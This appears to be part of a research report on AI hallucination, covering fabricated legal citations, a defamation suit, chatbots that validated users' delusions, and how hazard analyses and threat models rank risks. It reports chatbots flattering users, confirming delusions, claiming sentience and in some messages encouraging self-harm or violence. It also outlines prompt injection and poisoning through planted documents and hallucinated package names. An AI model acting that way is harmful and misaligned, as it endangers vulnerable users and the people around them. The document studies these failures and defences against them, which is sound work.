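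Shahid might have lost the appeal if the fake cases had been harder to spot. There was no transcript of the original hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The nonexistent cases overcame that presumption. A real case with a badly distorted holding might have been harder to notice.

In litigation, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes. Medicine mostly lacks this safeguard, since no one is paid to find fault with an AI scribe's note. But the safeguard depends on a careful opponent. In a 2026 Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides filed AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case. Some judges have begun to criticize lawyers who fail to report their opponents' fake citations, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026).

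People without lawyers also file fake authorities most often. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), argues that they understandably turn to cheap AI tools because most people can't afford a lawyer, and calls it a scandal that these tools have failed so many of them. Holding the filer responsible is reasonable for a lawyer, who is trained to check citations and charges for the work. But people representing themselves can lose a case over an error they had little chance of recognizing. Canadian courts seem to take some account of this. Droit-inc reports that 83 per cent of the decisions there involved people representing themselves, and that about 77 per cent of the filings examined led to a warning or no recorded sanction.

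### Real cases that say something else

Checking that a case exists is not enough. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the judge separated inventions from other faults so he could penalize only the clearest ones.

| Fault in the citation | Did the judge call it "fabricated"? |
|---|---|
| A real, relevant case with the wrong volume or page number | No |
| A correct citation with the wrong case name | No |
| A real case on the right topic, with its holding completely misdescribed | No, though it might deserve a sanction |
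| A case that is not where the brief places it and has nothing to do with the point | Yes |
| A case that nobody can find by name | Yes |

When MacMull pointed out that *Himmelstein v. Comcast* did not exist, Feldman tried to defend the citation with a search result for a real case with almost the same name. That case was in a different volume and concerned credit reporting, not the New York consumer law he was discussing. Under the fourth row of this test, his citation would count as fabricated even if he had meant that case.

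The misdescribed holding in the third row is a hallucination but not a fabrication, since the case exists. An invented quotation from a real case is a fabrication in the sense used here, because no judge wrote the words. The *Jimenez-Fogarty* test, however, covers only invented cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent misrepresented real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. Software that only checked whether each case existed would therefore miss nearly half of the errors. The true share of misrepresentations and false quotations may be higher, because people are less likely to notice them than invented cases.

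Asking a model to correct its own work does not replace reading the cited cases. In the Louisiana case, a law clerk had found other invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without looking at it. Mondaq describes a Connecticut litigant who consulted four AI platforms and still filed four fabricated citations.

### Research tools made for lawyers

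Tools that search a legal database before answering should invent fewer cases, but measurements of how much they help are old. In tests from 2024, Magesh and others found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent for commercial tools, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites that range as the rate for such systems. In an older Stanford test that Watkins quotes, ChatGPT 3.5 and two other general models hallucinated at least 75 per cent of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The two tests used different questions, so the gap between their results does not measure the benefit of searching.

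Court decisions don't give us a current error rate either. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named a tool. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. Which has the worse record per use depends on how often lawyers use each for this kind of work. If they use ChatGPT ten times as often, for example, the specialist products have the worse record. According to AFP, Charlotin's data suggest that specialist tools are more reliable, but without usage figures this is only an impression.

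The tools can still fail. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Thomson Reuters, owner of the legal research service Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted suppliers. Charlotin has also compared vendors' past and present marketing. Most of the main vendors overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

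A law firm choosing between tools would learn more from its own test. It could put a few hundred of its lawyers' recent questions to each tool and have someone read every cited case. The reader should record invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed holdings separately, because a tool that links only to real cases might still misdescribe many of their holdings.

### False accusations against real people

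Lawyers who file invented cases had a chance to check them first, but a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. It replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The real suit had nothing to do with Walters. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial.

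The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's claim as fact, because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Riehl soon established that the claim was false and did not publish it. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and that he had suffered no actual loss. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew that ChatGPT made things up. The judge considered this too general, since the question was whether OpenAI knew, or recklessly ignored, that this particular statement was false.

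OpenAI and Feldman both knew, or should have known, that models hallucinate. That knowledge supported the finding of bad faith against Feldman but did not make OpenAI liable. The legal tests differ, and Feldman also had a better opportunity to check. He had 60 citations in front of him and a duty to read the cases before he signed, whereas OpenAI could not have had someone read each of ChatGPT's answers before it reached a user.

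Developers can still influence how often their models guess, as the wide differences between models on *AA-Omniscience* suggest. But a ruling that general knowledge of a model's errors is not enough for liability, combined with an on-screen warning, gives them little legal reason to reduce guessing. The opposite rule, making developers liable for every false statement because they know their models sometimes err, would make it hard to offer a chatbot at all.

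The *Walters* ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts, and its facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. The only known reader was a sceptical journalist who checked the claim, and Walters had not asked for a correction before he sued. OpenAI's position would be weaker if someone had reported a specific false accusation and the chatbot kept repeating it to people who believed it. Such a report is most useful when the falsehood recurs, whether the model generates it without outside interference or learned it from a planted source. If the model names a different crime each time, the victim may not learn of an accusation until after someone has acted on it.

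## Mental health: false beliefs confirmed in conversation

Some people bring a chatbot a false belief about their own lives, which is harder to check than a legal case or a clinical trial, and the chatbot agrees with it over hundreds or thousands of messages. Since 2025, journalists, psychiatrists and courts have dealt with people who came to believe that they had made a historic discovery, that the chatbot was conscious or that someone was watching them. In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence.

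The intrinsic view partly explains why chatbots confirm false beliefs, since training can make a model agree too readily, but its mathematics concerns facts missing from the training text, and here the user supplies the false claim. The attack view fits no better, because the user believes the claim and gains nothing from the error. Even behaviour that looks like an attack can be sincere. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into many conversations. An attacker might use the same technique, but this user seems to have believed they were keeping a companion alive.

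### How the loop runs

Suppose a man who has slept badly for a week thinks he has found a formula that predicts power cuts. He asks a chatbot whether the idea is original. The chatbot calls it a remarkable insight, perhaps because post-training rewarded answers that please people.

He then asks who might want to suppress it. His question assumes the formula works, and the chatbot answers with a list of energy companies. He mentions a van has been parked outside his house for two days, and the chatbot replies that someone in his position would be wise to be careful.

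By now the transcript contains the chatbot's statements as well as the man's, and they describe the formula as important and the van as suspicious. The software feeds the whole transcript back into the model for each new reply, so a reply that fits what came before will build on both claims. The man reads the replies as a second opinion, though they derive largely from what he typed, and the next day he starts with a stronger claim.

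A fact-checker would find little to correct, because the companies exist and the van was there. The errors concern the formula's value and its supposed link to the van, and no database covers either.

### Hallucination, sycophancy or both

Sycophancy is a reason a model produces a reply, while hallucination means the reply is false or unsupported, so a reply can involve either, both or neither.

| Possible reply to the man | False or unsupported? | Sycophantic? |
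|---|---|---|
| "That sounds frightening." | No | No |
| "What will you do with the formula?" | No | Yes, if the model goes along with the premise to please him |
| "This is a historic discovery." | Yes | Yes |
| "Someone published this formula in 1962." (Nobody did.) | Yes | No |

The third reply is the typical one in these cases. Researchers could check whether it is sycophantic by giving the model the same formula twice, once from a user who thinks it brilliant and once from a user who thinks it worthless. If the verdict changes to match the user's opinion, the model is being sycophantic. If the model praises the formula both times, it is bad at judging formulas.

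The second reply contains no false statement, so it would pass a test for hallucinations, but it still encourages the man. The third reply might also pass a test of faithfulness to the supplied text, because the man's own messages support it.

### Osler's argument

Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, thinks the debate about hallucination has focused too much on outputs. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) distinguishes a chatbot that hallucinates "at" us, by giving a false answer, from a process in which we hallucinate "with" it.

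Osler starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools and other people. Its best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook to look up addresses. On this theory, the notebook is part of his memory. The more he trusts a tool, and the more personal and accessible it is, the more it counts as part of his thinking. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can meet these conditions at least as well as a notebook. Osler says that if the chatbot adds a nonexistent museum to Otto's list of favourite places, the false output has distorted his remembering itself.

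In Osler's main case, the error begins with the user. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin, and its replies had expressed approval of him and his plan. Sarai could store the plan as a notebook could, but it also answered as a friend might, and people rely on one another's answers to tell what is real. Osler argues that this double role, as a tool and as something like another person, lets a private delusion feel shared.

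One reply is that a thing can influence a process without being part of it. Someone who encourages a friend's delusion contributes to it, but the friend is the person who is deluded. We could describe Chail the same way, as a man who held false beliefs and read messages that strengthened them. Osler expects some readers to reject her theory and says that her practical points hold without it. She seems right, since researchers need to study whole conversations whether or not a delusion can literally extend across a person and a program.

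She also speculates that Sarai's approval helped turn belief into action, since psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Chail's case is weak evidence for this. We know about his conversations because he acted, and nobody has counted the people who received similar approval and didn't act.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that the popular term "AI psychosis" lumps together different conditions, and that messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions are much older than chatbots. Hudon and Stip (2025) use the term as a descriptive label, not a diagnosis. According to Nielsen and Osler, the new element may be "existential drift", in which a person feels rooted in a shared world while retreating into a private one. Drift need not involve delusion, so counting false statements could miss it.

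### What the chat logs contain

The most detailed evidence comes from 19 people who shared their chat logs with Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team. These people, or their families, had reported psychological harm. Many belonged to a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the team could identify the chatbot model, it was mostly GPT-4o. The team used a language model to label each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 77.9 per cent of a validation sample.

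Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Such messages may prolong conversations, or they may be more common among people who are already absorbed.

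Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. There were also 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 17 and 33 per cent, and doesn't explain the difference.

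Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same logs to ask who drives the loop. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect fades exponentially. After t turns it is

β · e^(−λt)

where β is its initial strength and λ its rate of decay. Strength is on the log-odds scale, on which adding 0.69 doubles the odds.

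| Direction of influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect soon disappears. The chatbot's effect on the user lasts longer and is the larger of the two after about two turns, though by then a single message from either one raises the odds of a delusional message from the other by less than a fifth. The effects of repeated messages add up, and the chatbot's effect on itself accumulates the most of the four. On average, its own earlier messages added 1.09 to the log-odds, roughly tripling the odds. Developers might therefore reduce delusional replies a lot by stopping a model from building on its own earlier replies.

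Mehta and colleagues found that their model fitted the data much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This counts against the idea that chatbots only echo their users, but it doesn't refute it. If a manic episode built up over an evening, the user's messages might grow more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot's replies could still help to predict them. The labels are also rough. About a third of the user messages that the software marked as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters.

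### Tests of whether models confirm or challenge

Chat logs show what happened with older models, but to compare models, researchers have to give them the same conversations. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Psychogenic Machine* with Psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. In each scenario, the user starts out lonely or curious, develops an early delusion, becomes fixed in it, and finally plans to act on it. The user states the delusion and the harmful intent openly in half the scenarios and disguises them as ordinary requests in the other half.

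A language model scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it carried on without taking a position and 2 if it validated the delusion. These were the average scores for seven of the eight models:

| Model | Average delusion score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 |

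The overall average was 0.91, which Au Yeung and colleagues describe as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. Although a score of 1 is neutral, the average and the standard deviation of 0.88 together imply that only about 22 per cent of replies were neutral, while 44 per cent challenged the delusion and 35 per cent validated it. Models did worse when the user disguised the delusion. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help.

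A clinician wrote these scenarios, so they may not resemble what a deluded person types. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead took 589 excerpts of real conversations, most about 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 people and had newer models reply to each user message. The excerpts came from the same collection of logs as the two studies above, so the three papers do not independently confirm one another.

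| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Claims of a relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

Measuring progress from the first column would overstate it, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies should look better. GPT-4o, the source of most of the original replies, dropped from 86.2 to 50.3 per cent when it answered again. Comparing 50.3 with 15.6 per cent is fairer and still shows a large improvement. "Delusional content" includes agreement with the user's delusion as well as claims by the chatbot to be conscious or to have abilities it lacks.

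Among other developers' models, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1 per cent of replies, and a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning did so in about 70 per cent. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. A safety test with only one question and one answer would not detect this increase.

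*DelusionEval* is also limited because the new model's replies never enter the conversation, so each excerpt keeps the old chatbot's flattery. The test measures whether a model will go along with a conversation that has already gone wrong. Passing or failing doesn't show whether the model itself would have caused the problem or prevented it.

The closest evidence on the models of September 2026 concerns flattery and human-like speech rather than delusions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 models continue real conversations and checked their replies for undesirable behaviour. Grok 4.7 did best, but it still failed 20.1 per cent of the checks and failed at least one check in 39 per cent of conversations. GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0 per cent of the checks. These results suggest that the conditions for the loop persist, but they do not measure how often a current model would confirm a delusion.

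Most tests also access models through a programming interface rather than the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. It found that conversations with nearly the same average score could develop very differently from turn to turn, so a low average can hide a conversation that ends badly.

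### Agreed fiction and false authority

Someone who asks a chatbot to play a ship's doctor on a voyage to Saturn will get invented patients and drugs. The user knows they are invented, and the story isn't presented as true, so it isn't a hallucination as defined here.

The ship's doctor character becomes dangerous if the user believes it is a real psychiatrist and stops taking a medicine on its advice. An invented helpline can delay help for someone who needs it immediately. Confirming a person's belief that they have a special mission may be worse, because it gives them a reason to dismiss anyone who objects.

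The difference lies in what the user believes, which can change during a conversation. One of the 19 people in the log study began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. The text alone may not reveal such a change. Moore and colleagues revised their labelling instructions many times to separate role-play from sincere statements, but some errors remained. They recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop claiming to be sentient or expressing love or friendship for users, though they acknowledge that such messages can have safe uses in stories. A less restrictive rule would let the chatbot stay in character until the user asks whether the character is real or says they plan to act on the story. The chatbot would then have to answer plainly.

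There is little research on false claims of professional credentials. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. Giving advice without a licence is different from claiming to have one, though either may mislead a user. The log study looked for chatbots that misrepresented their abilities, but the software's labels for this barely matched the human raters' (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the study can't show reliably how often it happens.

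### Why the usual checks fail

A clinician who doubts the Penhallow trial can search for it, and a litigant who cites a fake case has an opponent with a reason to expose it. The man with the formula has neither safeguard, because his conversation is private and there are no records for checking whether a van is following someone.

The chatbot can't check his story either. In Osler's example, she told Claude that her mother was hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault. Claude accepted this as a difficult family situation and suggested hiring a lawyer. Better knowledge of the world would not have helped much, because Claude's only information about her mother came from Osler, so she doubts that built-in fact-checking will solve the problem.

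In medicine and law, developers and regulators rely on a person to review the output. In these conversations, that person is the user, whose judgement is impaired. He may take other people's doubts back to the chatbot and ask it whether to believe them. A second chatbot would get the same one-sided account. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting delusions is often ineffective, so even a model that disagrees with him may achieve little.

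Someone other than the user has to check the belief. A friend can notice that the user has stopped sleeping and talks differently from last month, but sees the chats only if the user shares them. The company that runs the chatbot can see the chats but not the rest of the user's life, so it would need a way to act on a warning from the friend.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints the claims of a woman suing as Jane Doe. She alleges that GPT-4o persuaded her former boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. When people close to him urged him to see a professional, he asked the chatbot, which allegedly rated him "level 10 in sanity". She says that OpenAI's automated system shut down his account in August 2025, that an employee restored it the next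 day, and that the company took no action after she reported him in November.

He also allegedly used the chatbot to write clinical-looking reports that described her as disturbed and dangerous, and sent them to her family and clients. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, she wants a court to stop ChatGPT from producing psychological diagnoses of identifiable people. If her account is accurate, the chatbot harmed the man by agreeing with his delusions, and he used its fabrications to attack her.

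In July 2026 Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI over conversations in 2025. He alleges that he repeatedly told ChatGPT about his medication, that it still validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ, and that the resulting delusion led him to attempt suicide. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the case, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). The company has said it trains its models to direct people who say they intend to harm themselves to real-world help. It withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o soon after releasing it in April 2025, and retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

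Two suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate and hers allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because of the parallel suit in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether the chatbot caused either death, but reasoned that the two questions are not necessarily the same.

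### What nobody knows about causation

Many of the people in these reports were already ill. Lines had a diagnosis before his conversations began, and psychiatrists judged that Chail had psychosis. Others report no such history, but someone who uses a chatbot every day and has a first episode of psychosis or mania will probably be using one when it starts. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television also supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them.

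The cases are also a selected group. People joined the log study because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion. There was no comparison group of similar people who talked to a chatbot and stayed well, or who talked to one that challenged them. Moore and colleagues had no data on diagnoses or health outcomes. They cite a review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and others, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That number comes from clinicians rather than the press, but it isn't a rate of harm among patients who use chatbots.

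OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. The estimate depends on the company's own detection methods, and small errors matter when the signs are so rare. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would make up about 70 per cent of the total. It could also miss people who hide their beliefs. Some people would experience psychosis or mania in any given week without a chatbot, so even a perfect count wouldn't show how many cases ChatGPT caused or made worse.

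Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to see whether users become deluded. OpenAI's records might offer a substitute. In April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, then withdrew it for reasons unrelated to any one user's health. OpenAI could use the same method to detect signs of mania in conversations from before, during and after the update, and compare people who used ChatGPT heavily throughout with people who hardly used it. If these signs rose and fell with the update only among the heavy users, that would be much better evidence of cause than any collection of cases. The update may have been too brief to show a slow effect, so finding no change would be less conclusive.

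## How the choice of framing changes a risk assessment

In medicine, law and mental health, the harm from a false answer depends mostly on what people do with it. A risk assessor also has to predict how many false answers there will be and whether they will come one at a time or all at once. Both depend on whether anyone is trying to cause the errors. A hospital that considers only accidents, or only attackers, may pay for the wrong safeguard.

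### Starting from normal use or from an enemy

In a hazard analysis, the assessor starts with normal use. They sample real outputs, count the errors, find out who relies on the outputs and estimate how many errors those people miss. Engineers who use methods such as FMECA often multiply scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to decide what to fix first. This can give a serious attack lower priority than a minor error. For example, with invented scores out of 10, a wrong appointment date rated 3, 7 and 4 gets 84, while a mass falsification of records that has never happened, rated 10, 1 and 8, gets 80.

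An assessor building a threat model asks who would want an error, what they can reach and how bad the result could be. A patient who wants opioids might hide an instruction in a referral letter, which would affect one note. A drug seller might tamper with a leaflet that many clinicians upload, and someone who broke into the software supplier's systems could alter thousands of notes. Many security teams use a checklist called STRIDE, whose six categories all assume an adversary: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

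*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses STRIDE to build a grid of four attacker goals and six techniques, and fills it with 507 kinds of attack, most of them taken from 932 research papers. The papers came from a database of attack research, so the grid has no row for errors that nobody caused. Of the 49 kinds of attack that hide instructions in outside material, 45 aim to hijack the system or its tools and 4 aim to disrupt the service. None aims only at a harmful output, where a leaflet that makes a chatbot cite the Penhallow trial would seem to belong. A hospital assessor who relied on this grid could therefore overlook that leaflet.

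### A hospital with 100,000 summaries

Suppose a hospital uses AI to write 100,000 patient summaries a year. The numbers in this example are invented. In ordinary use, 1.5 per cent of the summaries contain a fabrication, 10 per cent of those fabrications are serious, and staff miss 20 per cent of the serious ones. The hospital also faces a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that reaches 5,000 notes. The attack succeeds in 90 per cent of them, half of the resulting fabrications are serious, and staff again miss 20 per cent of the serious ones.

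| | Ordinary use, per year | Attack, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notes exposed | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Notes with a fabrication | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Serious fabrications | 150 | 2,250 |
| Serious and unnoticed | 30 | 450 |
| Average per year | 30 | 9 |

In this example, an attack that would cause 450 harmful errors has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, so it adds an average of 9 errors a year. An assessor who does only a hazard analysis counts the 30 harmful errors expected each year without an attack, but misses the possibility of 450 in a single year. If the assessor does only a threat model, the assessment covers the attack, which has about an 18 per cent chance of happening at least once in a decade, but leaves out the 300 other errors expected over that period.

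Suppose the hospital can afford only one of three equally priced safeguards. A model that guesses less would cut ordinary fabrications by 60 per cent but would not stop attacks. Screening incoming documents for hidden instructions would cut the attack's effect by 80 per cent. Having a second person check the serious statements would halve the number of errors that go unnoticed, whatever their cause.

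| Safeguard | Ordinary errors prevented | Attack errors prevented, on average | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses less | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Document screening | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Second check | 15 | 4.5 | 19.5 |

An assessor who used only the hazard analysis would choose the new model, which prevents 18 harmful errors a year, over the second check, which prevents 15. An assessor who used only the threat model would choose document screening, which prevents 7.2 a year, over the second check, which prevents 4.5. Adding the two columns shows that the second check prevents the most harm, at 19.5 errors a year. In this example, using only the threat model is the much worse mistake, because document screening prevents 12.3 fewer errors a year than the second check. The new model prevents only 1.5 fewer a year on average, but it would leave all 450 harmful errors in place if an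 attack occurred.

The 2 per cent is the least certain number here, because the hospital can measure its fabrication rate but not the chance of an attack that has never occurred. A rough estimate is enough to choose between the options, though. If p is the yearly chance of an attack, the second check prevents 15 + 225p harmful errors a year, the new model prevents 18, and the screening prevents 360p. The second check is therefore best when p is between about 1.3 and 11 per cent (one attack every 75 years to one every nine). The new model is best below that range, and the screening is best above it.

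A hospital might also decide not to rely on averages. If it could cope with 100 harmful errors in a year but not with 400, it might choose the screening, which would reduce the harmful errors from the attack from 450 to 90. The second check would leave 225.

These sums also leave out what would happen without the AI. NIST notes in its generative AI profile that calling something harmful presumes a baseline that it makes worse. If doctors writing their own summaries would have made 25 serious, unnoticed errors a year, the AI adds only 5 in ordinary use. Most of the attack's 9 would probably be new, because hidden instructions don't work on doctors. So attacks could account for more of the harm that comes from adopting the system, even though they cause fewer errors in total. The total error counts still apply when choosing between safeguards, since preventing an error is worth the same whether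 or not a doctor might have made it.

### When errors come together

Clustering doesn't change the average number of errors, but it makes that average harder to estimate. Suppose that half of the hospital's 30 ordinary errors a year come from faulty software updates, and that a bad update arrives once in ten years and causes 150 harmful errors. The long-run average is still 30, but in nine years out of ten the hospital sees only about 15, and an assessor who measured the rate in one of those years would underestimate it by half. A threat model wouldn't cover this problem either, because no attacker is involved. The scenario is realistic, since a change of prompt alone made the notes in Asgari and colleagues' study much more dangerous.

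The problem grows when many hospitals use the same model. NIST calls this an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that it makes systems more prone to correlated failures. If ten hospitals like this one had separate systems, each with its own 2 per cent risk, the chance of at least one suffering an attack each year would be 18 per cent, usually with 450 harmful errors. If all ten relied on one supplier and an attacker could reach them through it, they would face a 2 per cent chance of 4,500 harmful errors. Both arrangements average 90 harmful errors a year. Each hospital's own risk assessment would be the same either way, so only a regulator or the supplier could see the difference.

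Correlation between checks, unlike correlation between errors, changes the average number of errors prevented. In the example, the second check caught only half of what the first had missed, because people tend to overlook the same plausible errors. If the second person missed 20 per cent independently of the first, only 6 ordinary errors a year would get past both, and the second check would prevent 24 instead of 15. It would also prevent an average of 7.2 attack errors a year, for a total of 31.2.

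An attacker can reverse this result by writing falsehoods that fool both people. The second check would then prevent 15 ordinary errors and no attack errors, and the model that guesses less would again be the better purchase. The same applies when a hospital uses a second AI program as the checker, especially if it is built on the same model as the first.

### Where official schemes put hallucination

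In its profile, NIST describes confabulation as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". It suggests that risks could be grouped so that confabulation is a malfunction, while information security risks, including prompt injection and data poisoning, come under misuse by people. NIST also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system that each risk threatens. For confabulation, these include being safe, valid and reliable, but not being "secure and resilient", which is listed under information security.

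NIST's boundary between the groups isn't absolute. It notes that some risks cut across them, and its discussion of confabulation mentions adversarial prompting as an emerging concern. Its example of harm is a confabulated summary of patient records that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis, which could happen with or without an attacker.

NIST's other reference work, the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, starts from the attacker's goals. It would classify a planted Penhallow paper as an integrity violation, because the paper makes the system serve the attacker's purpose. The taxonomy doesn't cover a Penhallow trial that a model invents on its own, because no one intended it.

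In 2019, Microsoft and researchers at Harvard drew a similar line between intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and unintentional ones. Their list predates today's chatbots and has no entry for hallucination, but its unintentional failures include "natural adversarial examples", which are ordinary, unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong. A harmless paraphrase that happens to trigger a hallucination fits that description well, so the scheme already separates the mathematical sense of "adversarial" from the hostile one.

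MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It includes hallucination as something to exploit, with one technique for finding names that models invent and another for registering those names. It covers only the errors that attackers exploit, such as the fake software packages, and assumes that models will make them.

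The European Union's AI Act legally distinguishes attacks from other failures. It will require developers of high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with separate duties for each. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, make it resilient to errors and faults, and, under cybersecurity, guard against data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err. The same hallucination is therefore a question of accuracy or robustness if a clinician triggers it by accident, but of cybersecurity if an attacker searched for the wording that triggers it. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which may exclude some note-writing tools.

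Academic surveys of security disagree about whether to include hallucination. Chen and colleagues include it, but Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, leave it out of their four categories of threat: prompt injection and jailbreaking, adversarial attacks, misuse by malicious people, and "intrinsic risks" from autonomous agents. They use "intrinsic" in yet another sense, for systems that might develop misaligned goals or deceive their users. Their survey therefore covers dangers that need no outside attacker, but not plain mistakes.

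### What practitioners fear and what goes wrong

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. According to HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, the ninth entry was "Overreliance" in 2024 and became "Misinformation" in 2025. The change moved the focus from the user who trusts a false answer to the answer itself.

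OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls misinformation a "core vulnerability" and names hallucination as a major cause. It describes two scenarios under the heading "Example Attack Scenarios". In the first, attackers publish malicious packages under names that coding assistants hallucinate. In the second, a company offers an inaccurate medical chatbot, patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP says the second scenario needs no attacker, so its list of security risks covers both framings.

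For the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August, the project's leaders compared their usual practitioner vote with incident records for the first time. They collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify, and gave the vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the two sources disagreed most about misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which was near the top in the incident records. Misinformation rose to seventh place in the new edition.

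Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

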